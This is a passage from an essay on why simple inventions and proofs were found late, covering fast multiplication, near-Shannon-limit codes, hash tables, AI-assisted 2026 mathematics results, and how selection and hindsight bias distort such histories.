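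The University of Seville article describes this as four thousand years defeated in a week. That overstates the lag, for the same reason that Gauss's date does for the FFT. With two-digit numbers, the trick saves one multiplication but requires three more additions or subtractions, which isn't worthwhile by hand. According to the article, Gauss rarely had to multiply numbers with many digits. From the seventeenth century on, people who did could use logarithm tables if an approximate answer was good enough. The trick probably didn't become useful until there were computers, so the lag was closer to ten years than four thousand.

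The Conversation calls Kolmogorov's reasoning an argument from ignorance, which seems a little harsh, because a long and careful search that finds nothing is evidence. His mistake was to treat everybody who had multiplied as a searcher. Millions of clerks and schoolchildren used the ordinary method without asking whether it was the best one, much as most weavers used the shuttle. Almost nobody may have looked for a better one before Kolmogorov posed the question.

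His prestige probably discouraged people from looking for a faster method over the next four years. Gashkov and Sergeev (2020) write in *Multiplication* that Karatsuba's result caused a sensation because many people had believed the school method was optimal. Andrei Toom, another Moscow student, published a faster method in 1963 that splits each number into more than two blocks. In 1971, Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen, who had already found a saving comparable to Karatsuba's for matrices, used the FFT to make multiplication much faster still. The belief that the school method was optimal seems to have held back the search until Karatsuba disproved it.

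### Codes near Shannon's limit

Few people were competing to solve the problems behind the FFT and Karatsuba's method. Error-correcting codes are a much harder test of the low-hanging-fruit argument, because engineers pursued a single goal for decades, agreed on how to measure it, and could earn a lot of money by reaching it.

A radio or telephone link carries bits, which are 0s and 1s, and noise corrupts some of them. A code adds extra bits that let the receiver correct these errors. The simplest kind is a parity bit, which records whether a group of bits contains an even or an odd number of 1s. In 1948 Claude Shannon of Bell Labs proved that a link has a maximum rate at which a good code can carry data almost without errors. For ordinary background noise, the maximum in bits per second is W log₂(1 + S), where W is the range of frequencies in use and S is the power of the signal divided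 by the power of the noise. Sending 2 bits per second for each unit of W requires S to be at least 2² − 1 = 3. An engineer can therefore use Shannon's limit to calculate the least power needed to send data at a given rate.

He proved that codes close to the limit exist, but he did not show how to build a practical one. Finding one was the field's central objective for the next half century, according to *Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006). Engineers express a code's distance from the limit in decibels, calculated as 10 times the base-10 logarithm of the power used divided by the minimum power. A gap of 3 decibels means using about twice the minimum.

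| Method | Gap in decibels | Power compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| No code | 7.8 | 6.0 times |
| Best codes before 1993, typically | 3.5 | 2.2 times |
| Turbo codes, 1993 | 0.5 | 1.12 times |
| Gallager's codes, improved version of 2001 | 0.04 | 1.01 times |

The figure for no code comes from Costello and Forney, and the next two come from Guizzo's *Closing In on the Perfect Code* (2004). The last comes from a simulation by Sae-Young Chung and colleagues (2001), who used blocks of ten million bits. The data rates and permitted error rates differ somewhat between the rows, so the comparison is rough.

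Claude Berrou and Alain Glavieux, two electronics professors in Brittany, presented turbo codes at a conference in Geneva in 1993. Their transmitter sends the data with two sets of parity bits. One encoder computes the first set from the data in its original order, and an identical encoder computes the second from the data in a scrambled order. The receiver has a decoder for each set. Each decoder estimates how likely each bit is to be a 1 and passes its estimates to the other decoder, which uses them to improve its own. After four to ten rounds, the two usually agree. A single decoder for a code this strong would have to search an enormous number of possible messages.

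Few experts believed the result, and many did not bother to read the paper. But other researchers soon reproduced it, and within a few years they found that an older method, low-density parity-check codes, worked about as well. Robert Gallager had invented these codes in his doctoral thesis at MIT in 1960. Each parity check in them covers only a few bits. For example, a check might say that bits 1, 2 and 4 contain an even number of 1s. If the receiver is fairly sure that bit 1 is a 1 and bit 2 is a 0, then bit 4 is probably a 1, and the receiver can use that estimate in the other checks that include bit 4. Each check covers few bits partly so that an estimate takes a long time to get back to the bit it started from, where the receiver could mistake it for new evidence.

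In the 1990s, David MacKay and Radford Neal devised a related family of codes, generalized it, and then realized that they had rediscovered Gallager's codes. MacKay and Neal (1996) reported in *Near Shannon Limit Performance of Low Density Parity Check Codes* that these codes came almost as close to the Shannon limit as turbo codes. Later versions came closer. Richardson and Urbanke (2003) write in *The renaissance of Gallager's low-density parity-check codes* that the field had largely ignored Gallager's codes until 1993.

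Hardware is again the usual excuse. David Forney, an MIT professor who worked on codes throughout this period, told Guizzo that Gallager's codes were far too complicated for the technology of the 1960s and 1970s. Gallager told MIT News that he'd had an inkling of how good his codes were but also suspected that they might not be, and that he had spent a long time trying to find out.

This explains the first twenty years better than the last ten. Researchers can simulate a code to discover that it is good, without needing a cheap chip. Measuring an error rate of one in 100,000 with reasonable confidence requires decoding about ten million bits. If running two decoders for ten rounds takes about 10,000 operations per bit, the simulation takes 100 billion operations, or a little over a day on a computer that does a million a second. University departments had such computers by about 1980. The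 parts of a turbo code were also available by then. Encoders of the right type dated from the 1950s, and Lalit Bahl and colleagues had published a suitable decoder in 1974. Berrou and Glavieux ran their first simulations in 1991. The lag was therefore about ten years, during which many skilled people were looking for this gain.

They missed it partly because of what they believed. MIT News reports that proposed codes tended to run into a barrier called the computational cutoff rate, which in practice could be only halfway to Shannon's limit. Some researchers concluded in the late 1970s that getting past such barriers was hopeless. Their education may also have narrowed the search. Costello and Forney recall that most textbooks in the field's first decades covered only algebraic codes, which aim to make any two valid messages differ in as many places as possible. The standard algebraic approach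 also rounded each incoming signal to 0 or 1 before decoding, which discards information about how certain each bit is and worsens performance by 2 to 3 decibels.

But not everyone in the field shared that assumption. A second group of researchers, closer to Shannon's own approach, did use the certainty of each bit, and Forney had shown in the 1960s that two codes in series worked better than one. Their methods apparently lacked feedback, in which a circuit returns part of its output to its input. Berrou and Glavieux were surprised that digital receivers did not use feedback, because it was routine in electronics.

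It is less clear whether turbo codes count as a simple improvement. Their inventors described them as made from "existing bricks that had never been put together in this way before", which fits that label well. But they also called the work painstaking and empirical, and every day Berrou wondered whether an error in his program was producing the results. The idea was simple to state and, by 1980, fairly simple to check, but not simple to find. Architecture researchers hope for gains of this kind. Narrowing the gap from 3.5 decibels to 0.5 halves the power needed for the same result, equivalent to a compute multiplier of 2.

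So the coding case is better evidence for a late gain in a crowded field than the hot blast is. Coding researchers had a precise measure of success and could test ideas easily, yet they still took about a decade to find a factor of two. They could also use Shannon's formula to calculate how much improvement remained, which architecture researchers cannot do.

### Failures of communication and failures of search

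If several people discover the same thing independently, it was probably not very hard to find. They repeat each other's work because the earlier discoverer did not publish, or published where the others did not look, so the failure is in communication rather than search. If only one person finds an idea, long after it became feasible and after others have tried, the search itself may have failed. Two recent results in mathematics and computer science are unusually clear examples.

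The failure of communication concerns a formula about matrices, which are square tables of numbers that describe how to stretch and turn space. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch. In 2019 three physicists studying particles called neutrinos, Peter Denton, Stephen Parke and Xining Zhang, noticed that they could get the sizes of an eigenvector's components from eigenvalues alone. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 2) and (2, 0) has eigenvalues 4 and −1. Deleting its first row and column leaves the single number 0, whose only eigenvalue is 0. If the eigenvector for 4 is scaled to length 1, the square of its first component is (4 − 0) ÷ (4 − (−1)) = 4/5. That eigenvector points along (2, 1), so a direct calculation also gives 2² ÷ (2² + 1²) = 4/5. Larger matrices follow the same pattern, with more factors in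 the numerator and denominator.

The physicists could not find the formula in the literature, so they wrote to the mathematician Terence Tao, who had not seen it either and proved it within hours. After the news spread, readers pointed out earlier appearances. *Eigenvectors from Eigenvalues*, by Denton, Parke, Tao and Zhang, describes many separate discoveries and a precursor from 1834. Although linear algebra is one of the most thoroughly studied parts of mathematics, mathematicians kept rediscovering the formula without making it widely known. This did little harm, because using the formula to find every component of an eigenvector requires solving an extra eigenvalue problem for each one, and standard methods are usually faster. Mathematicians would have been less likely to forget a formula that saved them time.

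Search failed in the case of hash tables, which programs use to store items in numbered slots and find them again quickly. A formula picks a slot for each new item, and if that slot is full, the program tries another. When one slot in x is free, trying slots at random takes about x attempts, or 100 in a table that is 99% full. In 1985 the computer scientist Andrew Yao conjectured that if a program puts each item in the first free slot it tries and never moves it, the number of attempts for the slowest insertions must grow at least in proportion to x.

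Martin Farach-Colton, Andrew Krapivin and William Kuszmaul proved him wrong in *Optimal Bounds for Open Addressing Without Reordering* (2025). One of their methods divides the table into sections of decreasing size. The program tries a small group of slots in the first section, then a small group in the second, and so on. The early sections fill up almost completely, which leaves room in the later ones. The number of sections and the size of the groups each grow like log x, so the number of attempts grows like (log x)². When x rises from 100 to 10,000, the number of attempts with random tries rises a hundredfold, but (log x)² only quadruples.

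Everything the method uses was available in 1985, and nobody has come forward with an earlier version. Krapivin, who had the first idea as an undergraduate, told *Quanta Magazine* that he did not know about Yao's conjecture. The forty-year lag is less alarming than it sounds, because few programmers needed the method. They can already make tables fast by leaving more slots free or moving items around, and the new method does neither. Some theorists probably looked for such a method, and others presumably didn't because they believed Yao's conjecture.

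Counting discoveries is not enough to tell the two failures apart, because good communication prevents rediscovery. Karatsuba published his method in 1962, and anybody who has needed it since then could read about it, so we will never know how many others would have found it. If he had not published it, it might have been rediscovered as often as the FFT. Statistical models of multiple discovery have to allow for this. We can, however, examine the period before the first publication. Nobody is known to have spent years on fast multiplication before Karatsuba, whereas the search for better codes had gone on for decades before Berrou and Glavieux.

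Coding researchers did not find turbo codes until about a decade after they could have tested them, and they also overlooked Gallager's solution, which was in print the whole time. They had reason to set it aside in 1960, but nothing prompted them to return to it when computers improved. In 1969, Cooley and colleagues drew on the history of the FFT to suggest rereading the older literature whenever computing devices change radically.

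Neural network researchers communicate much faster than Lanczos or Gallager could, and a proposal for a new architecture can now reach the whole field within a day. That speed helps less when an idea's benefit appears only at a larger scale. Lanczos published a method that would cut the work on 1,024 measurements by a factor of 100, but his own examples stopped at 64. An architectural change that does little in the small networks its inventor can afford to test could be forgotten in the same way, because readers would have little reason to remember it when larger networks became affordable.

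## Famous mathematical problems with short or explicit answers

The fast Fourier transform and good codes came late partly because computers were slow. Slow computers explain much less of the delay in pure mathematics, where a proof or a counterexample needs only paper and people have certainly tried to solve the famous problems. In 2026, AI systems helped answer three problems that had been open for 57 to 87 years. One answer fits in a social-media post, another takes a few pages, and the third needs little beyond the algebra of polynomials.

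People talk about these three problems partly because the answers turned out to be short, so we can't use them to estimate how often that happens. But we can ask what the specialists who missed the answers had in common.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map is a set of formulas, built only from addition and multiplication, that turn several numbers into the same number of outputs. For example, one map turns (x, y) into (x + y², y). Another polynomial map undoes this by subtracting the square of the second output from the first. Some polynomial maps cannot be undone because they send two different inputs to the same output.

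The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much the map stretches or squeezes space near each point. It usually varies from point to point, and where it is zero the map folds or crushes space. In the example it is 1 everywhere. Any polynomial map with a polynomial inverse has a nonzero constant determinant. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether the reverse is also true. The Jacobian conjecture is that every polynomial map with a nonzero constant determinant has a polynomial inverse.

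On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample that he had found with the AI model Claude Fable 5. It turns (x, y, z) into these three outputs:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map has degree 7, because its longest term is x³y³z. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the first input, every term vanishes except the z in the first output. For the second, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The first output is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are zero. Computing the determinant takes longer but is routine calculus. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed all of it with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

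Another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem, and Fable worked on it during the football World Cup final, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Alpöge did not publish his prompts or the model's output with the announcement, so it is unclear how much he guided the model and how many attempts failed.

Many people tried before him, though nobody has counted them. Stephen Smale put the conjecture on his 1998 list of problems for the next century. Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, both famous in their day, offered proofs that contained errors, as Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, recounts in Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) lists valid results, which also point towards a proof. They include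 a proof for maps of degree 2 and a demonstration that settling one special kind of cubic map would settle every case.

It is harder to establish what the specialists believed. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook asked Claude, which replied that mathematicians had been divided, but a chatbot's answer is weak evidence. Some people did take the possibility of a simple counterexample seriously. Lee quotes a 2017 comment saying that, for all anybody knew, a smart undergraduate could just write one down.

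The two-variable case may have misled people. It is the natural place to start, and the mathematician T. T. Moh had verified the conjecture there for every map up to degree 100. Anyone guided by that result would hardly have expected a counterexample of degree 7 in three variables. Gao and *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) both note that the two-variable case was still open in November 2026.

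### Whether reasoning could have led to the map

Trying polynomials at random would not have worked. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Terence Tao calculates that the Jacobian determinant of a degree-7 map in three variables can have about 1,300 coefficients that must all vanish, while each of the map's three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

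Tao then rebuilt the map from a familiar operation, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) is t − 1 times t² − 5t + 6, t − 2 times t² − 4t + 3, and t − 3 times t² − 3t + 2, so multiplication sends three different pairs of factors to the same cubic. But we can reverse it near any one of these pairs. If the cubic changes slightly, its roots move slightly, and as long as the root of the linear factor stays apart from the other two, we can follow it and recover both factors. Multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not globally, as a counterexample must be.

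It has more inputs than outputs, though, since a linear and a quadratic polynomial have five coefficients between them and the cubic has four. Tao imposes two conditions. One fixes the scale of the factors and keeps their roots apart, and the other fixes a combination of the cubic's coefficients. This leaves three outputs and a curved three-dimensional set of inputs inside a five-dimensional space. The construction gives a counterexample only if a polynomial change of variables flattens that set into ordinary three-dimensional space, which is possible for very few such sets. Apart from trivial variations, there are three ways to impose the second condition, and one of them works. Tao calls this a miracle and says he has no fully satisfying geometric reason for it.

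A second explanation uses the tangent lines of a curve. Two tangents to a parabola pass through any point outside it, and more complicated curves have more tangents through a typical point. A map that takes a tangent line and a position along it to a point in the plane therefore sends several inputs to the same output. The map's determinant isn't constant, but a third variable makes it possible to cancel the varying factor. Gao credits this explanation to David Speyer and calls the mechanism "strikingly classical".

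Mathematicians in 1939 understood roots of cubics and tangents of curves, so the feasible date is no later than the date of the question, and the lag is 87 years. Counterexamples were also not rare. Gao reports that a mathematician named Gallagher had an infinite family of them the day after Alpöge's announcement, and Gao constructed new ones with four and five variables, with help from Fable. But Tao, Speyer and Gallagher all knew that a counterexample existed and what it looked like. Tao remarks that his curved set looks at first like a poor candidate for flattening, so someone who thought the conjecture was probably true would have had good reason to stop there.

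### Erdős problem 1196

A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of them divides another. The primes form a primitive set, and so do the numbers from 51 to 100, because doubling any of those gives more than 100. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős gave each primitive set a score, the sum of 1/(n log n) over its members, where log is the natural logarithm. The primes have the maximum score, about 1.64. In 1966, Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that the maximum falls towards 1 as the smallest number allowed in the set grows. The conjecture is number 1196 on a website of Erdős's problems.

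The current proof starts from chains of numbers in which each divides the next, such as 1, 2, 6, 12. A chain like this contains at most one member of any primitive set. Suppose we build a random chain that contains each number n with probability 1/(n log n). Since the chain can't contain two members of the set, the probabilities for all the members add up to at most 1. This sum is the set's score.

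The remaining task is to find a chain with nearly the right probabilities. Since a 1935 paper by Erdős, people had in effect been using the chain that removes the largest prime factor at each step, going from 12 to 4 to 2 to 1. With that chain, the argument gives a limit of about 1.78. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, had reduced the limit to 1.399 by more elaborate means, and then got stuck. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, explain that the old chain was a poor start because the argument that uses it also covers a wider class of sets, for which 1.78 is the true limit. Refining that argument therefore could not have lowered the limit to 1.

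The new chain moves from n to n/q, where q is a randomly chosen divisor of n that is a prime p or a power of p. Each q has probability log p ÷ log n. From 12 the chain moves to 6 with probability 28%, to 4 with 44% and to 3 with 28%. The probabilities always add up to 1 by a textbook identity, which for 12 is log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log 12. When the same process runs upwards from 1, it passes through each large n with probability very close to 1/(n log n), and the conjecture follows.

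The idea came from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, in response to a single prompt from Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics. Price told Scientific American, for its article *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, that he hadn't known what the problem was. The model's proof was badly written, and experts had to work out what it meant and shorten it. Tao told the magazine that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves and "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one".

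Accounts of that first move differ slightly. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, relays comments that earlier attempts began by translating the problem into probability theory, whereas GPT stayed with whole numbers. But the version that Alexeev and colleagues published uses probabilities extensively, so the obstacle seems to have been the particular process people started from rather than probability itself.

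Few people had worked on this problem. Alexeev and colleagues credit the bound of 1.399 to Lichtman, building on work by Erdős and Zhenxiang Zhang, and a few others had worked on related questions. The same method also gave a shorter proof that the primes have the highest score, which Lichtman had first proved in 2022. It proved a second conjecture from 1966 as well, and a corrected form of a third that researchers regarded as central to the subject. Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto who is critical of the hype about AI in mathematics, told Castelvecchi that this result was "reasonably interesting", unlike other recent AI solutions to Erdős problems.

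### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The standard method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices uses n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the result, or n³ in all. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any method can reach or come arbitrarily close to. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. By applying it repeatedly to blocks within larger matrices, he showed that the exponent is at most log₂ 7, or about 2.81. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), he had been trying to prove that eight multiplications were necessary, much as Karatsuba found his shortcut while trying to prove that none existed.

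The last column of this table gives n raised to the exponent for n = 10,000. It leaves out the constant factors, which are enormous for every method after Strassen's, so it only compares the exponents.

| Date | Method | Exponent | Value for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | Standard method | 3 | 1,000 billion |
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.81 | 170 billion |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.376 | 3.2 billion |
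| 2026 | Last refinements of their approach | 2.3712 | 3.1 billion |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | 2.258 | 1.1 billion |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 | 1 billion |

From 1990 on, every record started from the same identity, which Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had published. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) cites eight papers that worked with it. A few researchers tried other approaches, such as group theory, without setting a record. Unlike Kolmogorov, these specialists thought improvement was possible, and many expected the true exponent to be 2. They kept to this identity because it had produced the record, even though each refinement gained less than the one before.

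OpenAI's models started instead from polynomial multiplication. The product of two polynomials with 100 coefficients each has 199 coefficients. We can find them by evaluating both polynomials at 199 points, multiplying the two values at each point, and fitting a polynomial to the results, so we need 199 multiplications instead of 10,000. To use this saving for matrices, we have to pack many separate products into a few polynomial multiplications.

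*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives a version of the packing that takes about a page. Suppose we want to multiply one polynomial A by each of P₁, P₂, P₃ and P₄.

1. Form the three differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and P₃ − zP₄, where z is the variable.
2. Multiply each difference by A.
3. Multiply the second result by z and the third by z², and add all three. The terms in the middle cancel, which leaves AP₁ − z³AP₄.
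4. Read off AP₁, and use it to recover AP₂ from the first result, then AP₃ and AP₄ from the others.

Three multiplications have produced four products. In general, c multiplications produce c + 1 products if c is large enough to keep the two remaining terms from overlapping. This saves nothing yet, because each difference is one coefficient longer than the originals. But if c is slightly larger, the useful part of one more product fits in the gap between the two remaining terms, so c multiplications produce c + 2 products.

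By repeating the trick in many variables at once, Pass turns this small gain into a recipe like Strassen's, with an exponent as close as we like to

3/2 × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) ÷ log(1 + 2/c).

For c = 10 this is 2.367, which beats the record reached after 36 years of refinement. For c = 100 it is 2.261. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

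The method's ingredients are elementary: a sum whose terms cancel, fitting a polynomial to its values, and Strassen's blocks within blocks. OpenAI's original proof relied on an abstract theory that Strassen developed in the 1980s, and it established the exponent without constructing an algorithm. Pass doesn't need that theory and gives the algorithm explicitly, as does Shpilka (2026) in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. But to get from the packing to the final algorithm, Pass has to add variables, exchange the roles of inputs and outputs, and remove the requirement that the products share the same A. A strong student could follow all this, but it would not fit in a few lines. The algorithm is also useless in practice because its constants are so large.

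The result from Doğan and colleagues is stronger evidence that specialists had overlooked something simple. They started with a small multiplication problem that Strassen had used in 1987 and whose computational complexity researchers already knew. They combined it with one new inequality, a version of a principle from OpenAI's proof. For the matrix multiplication exponent ω, this gives 4 ≥ 6^(ω/3), so ω ≤ 3 log 4 ÷ log 6, or about 2.321. This bound is lower than those in all eight papers built on the identity of 1990. The inequality is simple to state and use, but its proof takes several pages, so it was probably not simple to find.

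In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) proved that no combination of OpenAI's ingredients gives an exponent below 9/4. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, OpenAI released a proof on 24 November that no method can do better, and formalized the result in the proof-checking program Lean. That makes the exponent exactly 9/4, not the 2 that many expected.

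### Answers that look simple only afterwards

All three answers may look easier to find now than they were for anybody searching without them.

Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the Jacobian conjecture since 1985, wanted to understand how somebody could have found Alpöge's counterexample without AI. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), he sets the map's third output to x + x²y + x³z, lets z appear in the other two only to the first power, and makes the simplest choice whenever the algebra leaves one open. Only three numbers are then unknown, and solving for them gives Alpöge's map, apart from a change of scale. The algebra is at undergraduate level throughout.

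But he got his starting point from the answer. A former student, Stefan Maubach, had noticed that the third output of Alpöge's map splits into factors, which is impossible for a map with a polynomial inverse. That reminded van den Essen of x + x²y, a polynomial he already knew, which splits in the same way. At first he thought that extending it to a counterexample in three variables was too much to hope for, but he later saw that it can be done. So an expert with four decades of experience knew part of the solution and had thought it unpromising.

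He makes at least six other choices, which look natural mainly because they succeed. If each had three plausible options, somebody without the answer would face 3⁶ = 729 routes, each with pages of algebra and no assurance that any would work. The simplified proofs for matrices have the same weakness as evidence, because Pass was reworking an existing proof, as were Doğan and colleagues.

Problem 1196 is the strongest example. GPT-5.4 Pro did not already have the answer but found a proof from one prompt, which suggests that the proof was fairly easy to find for a searcher who didn't begin with the usual approach. It may still have been hard for people, since Litt describes the models' knowledge of existing mathematics as superhuman, and the identity behind the new chain was familiar mainly in neighbouring parts of number theory. Price had also been giving the chatbot one Erdős problem after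 another, and this was the success that made the news. OpenAI's failures are even less visible. Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that when the company announced solutions to ten other open problems, its researcher Noam Brown mentioned that it had tried further major problems without success.

Some answers, however, still look complicated in hindsight. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in 1995 with a supplement by Wiles and Richard Taylor, runs to about 130 pages. Mathematicians simplified parts of it over the next thirty years, but it is still long. The matrix result has two halves, and so far only one has been shortened. Less than six weeks after OpenAI released its method for reaching 9/4, Doğan and colleagues had reduced the core of the argument to about a page. The other half, a proof that no method can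 beat 9/4, takes 111 pages, according to Maier. It shows that a faster method would let us compress certain networks, which test whether a list contains repeated words, below a limit that other new papers establish. This proof is only days old, so somebody may still shorten it.

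## How selected stories mislead and how to guard against it

Essayists pick inventions because they came late, and the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture made the news partly because it was short. Tabarrok's *Ideas Behind Their Time* follows up his 2010 post, which named experimental economics, randomized clinical trials and the film effect known as bullet time as late ideas. Readers add to lists like this by suggesting more late inventions, and hardly anyone suggests one that came on time. Choosing cases by how they turned out is called selection on the outcome, and it makes late inventions look more common than they are.

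### Twenty late inventions out of how many?

A list of twenty late inventions doesn't show how common late inventions are, because the twenty could have come from 2,000 inventions (a rate of 1%) or from 40 (a rate of 50%). Drawing ten inventions at random from the full set will usually show which rate is right. The chance that none of the ten is late is 90% if the rate is 1%, but about 1 in 4,600 if twenty of the 40 are late.

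Milder selection also misleads. Suppose 20 of 2,000 inventions came late, and historians write about half of the late ones but only 1% of the others. They will produce 10 stories of late inventions and about 20 of prompt ones. Someone who reads all 30 will think that a third of inventions come late, when the true figure is 1%.

Choosing cases by their outcome also spoils explanations of why inventions come late. The political scientist Barbara Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gives an example from economic development. Scholars had studied five fast-growing countries (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), seen that all five governments kept trade unions weak, and concluded that this helped growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on how far they repressed labour, and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. The relationship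 disappeared, because slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often. When she looked only at East Asia, repression did seem to help, but that region grew unusually fast, so choosing it was close to choosing countries by their growth.

Explaining late discoveries by a shared blind spot has the same weakness. The ironmasters all believed cold air was better, many coding researchers thought the cutoff rate was a real barrier, and everyone who worked on Erdős problem 1196 started with the same move. But searchers in fields that improved promptly may have shared just as many mistakes, and nobody has had a reason to write those down. To test the explanation, somebody would have to look for shared false beliefs in fields chosen without regard to how quickly they improved.

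### Judging an answer after seeing it

American law refuses patents for obvious inventions, so judges and jurors have to decide whether an invention would have been obvious before anyone made it. To test how well people can do this, Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, described a problem and the existing technology to law students and asked whether a solution would be obvious. When the problem was how to teach baseball pitching without individual coaching, 24% said yes. He told other students the actual solution, a ball with the finger positions marked on it, and 76% said it was obvious. For a fishing lure that tastes of salt, the figure rose from 23% to 59%. Warning jurors about hindsight did not reduce the effect.

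In *Not So Obvious after All*, Lunney and Johnson (2012) doubt that this is a bias. They point out that Mandel changed his question from whether "a" solution was obvious to whether this particular solution was. His students also knew little about the technology, so they may have reasonably taken the answer as a clue to how hard the problem was. Lunney and Johnson ran their own test, in which the problem was to make a cheap toothbrush that cleaned as well as floss and an ultrasonic brush do. Of the students who weren't given the answer, 48% thought a solution would be obvious, compared with 70% of those who were.

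They then showed another group four designs and said that only one had been invented, without saying which. Only 38% called the real design obvious, which suggests that hiding the real answer among decoys can reduce hindsight bias. But 90% called the first design on the page obvious, and the figure fell steadily to 6% for the fourth. The real design was always second, so its position may explain much of the result, and researchers who use decoys should shuffle them.

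A searcher has to produce an idea, which is harder than agreeing that somebody else's idea is obvious, so neither experiment measured quite what we need to know about late inventions. Giving people only the problem and counting how many propose the solution would be more informative.

Courts also long guarded against hindsight by asking why nobody else had thought of the invention if it was so easy. A historian who relied on this same low-hanging-fruit argument could never find a case in which many people missed something easy, because their failure would always count as proof that it was hard.

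### Crawford's standards of evidence

Many claims that an invention came late begin with an old device that looks like a modern one. *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, an essay on Crawford's blog, uses the example of a hollow ball that spins when steam escapes from two bent pipes, which Hero of Alexandria described in the first century. The ball could not have driven a pump or a mill, though people sometimes conclude from it that the Romans could have had steam power. It is a small turbine, whereas Thomas Newcomen's engine of the 1700s moved a piston back and forth and needed a shed to house it. By one analysis that Crawford cites, James Watt's later engine produced a quarter of a million times as much torque, or turning force, as Hero's ball.

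Crawford suspected this before he looked up the torque, because he thought it impossible that people as clever and hardworking as Newcomen and Watt had all missed a solution as simple as Hero's. This is the low-hanging-fruit argument again, and here it led him to the right answer. But it assumes that crowds rarely miss simple things, so it can't count as evidence of how often they do. The torque figure is usable evidence because it doesn't depend on that assumption.

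His first standard is to compare the devices themselves rather than rely on a loose description that fits both. His second is that an invention has to be practical, so he credits Edison's laboratory with the light bulb because earlier bulbs burned out too quickly or needed expensive platinum.

Crawford also asks for different evidence depending on the claim. His model for showing that an invention could not have come earlier is the electronic computer. The ENIAC, completed at the University of Pennsylvania in 1945, multiplied more than 2,000 times as fast as the Harvard Mark I, which used mechanical relays. People badly wanted fast calculation, especially during the war. Several teams had already built working machines without vacuum tubes, but all were far slower. So Crawford is confident that a practical computer had to wait for the vacuum tube amplifier of 1907.

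This sets the earliest possible date but not the lag, which could be anything up to 38 years. The ENIAC had over 17,000 tubes, and Crawford isn't sure whether early tubes were reliable enough. If they were, engineers may have lacked only the idea.

To show that an invention could have come earlier, he wants every part, material and manufacturing process checked, since any of them might have been missing. This is sensible for a single case, but in a count of many inventions it biases the rate of late ones downward if every doubtful case is recorded as prompt. Suppose that out of 100 inventions, ten are clearly late, 60 are clearly prompt and 30 are uncertain. The rate of late inventions is between 10% and 40%, but recording the uncertain ones as prompt would give 10%.

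### Wrong dates and missing inventions

A count of late discoveries can also wrongly include inventions that were only adopted late. The Roots of Progress mentions that Koreans had a press with movable type before Gutenberg, but that it did not catch on for lack of a market. A historian who starts from Gutenberg would wrongly record that nobody had thought of movable type before him. Dating Gallager's codes by their first wide use would put their discovery in the 2000s, although he described them in 1960. Crawford's insistence on practical versions makes this mistake easier, because it moves the date of an invention towards the date when people could use it. Recording separate dates for the first description, the first useful version and wide use solves this problem.

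These errors mostly exaggerate how often searchers fail. But every list also omits the inventions that nobody has found yet, which makes failure look rarer than it is.

In a hypothetical twenty-year-old field, one simple improvement has become feasible each year. Searchers find nine in ten of these within months but take forty years to find the rest. A historian of the field would count 18 improvements, all found promptly, and report that none came late. The true share of slow discoveries is 10%, but the historian misses the other two improvements because no one has found them yet.

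This weakens Crawford's observation that gaps of several decades have become rare. An improvement that became feasible in 2000 and takes forty years to find can't appear on a list until 2040. Recent lags would therefore look short even if searchers had not improved. Neural network research has the same problem, since it has been crowded for less than fifteen years. A historian can reduce the error by studying improvements that were feasible before 1900, which searchers have had more than a century to find. But fields from that time had fewer searchers and slower communication, so they are a worse guide to architecture research.

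### The reference class problem

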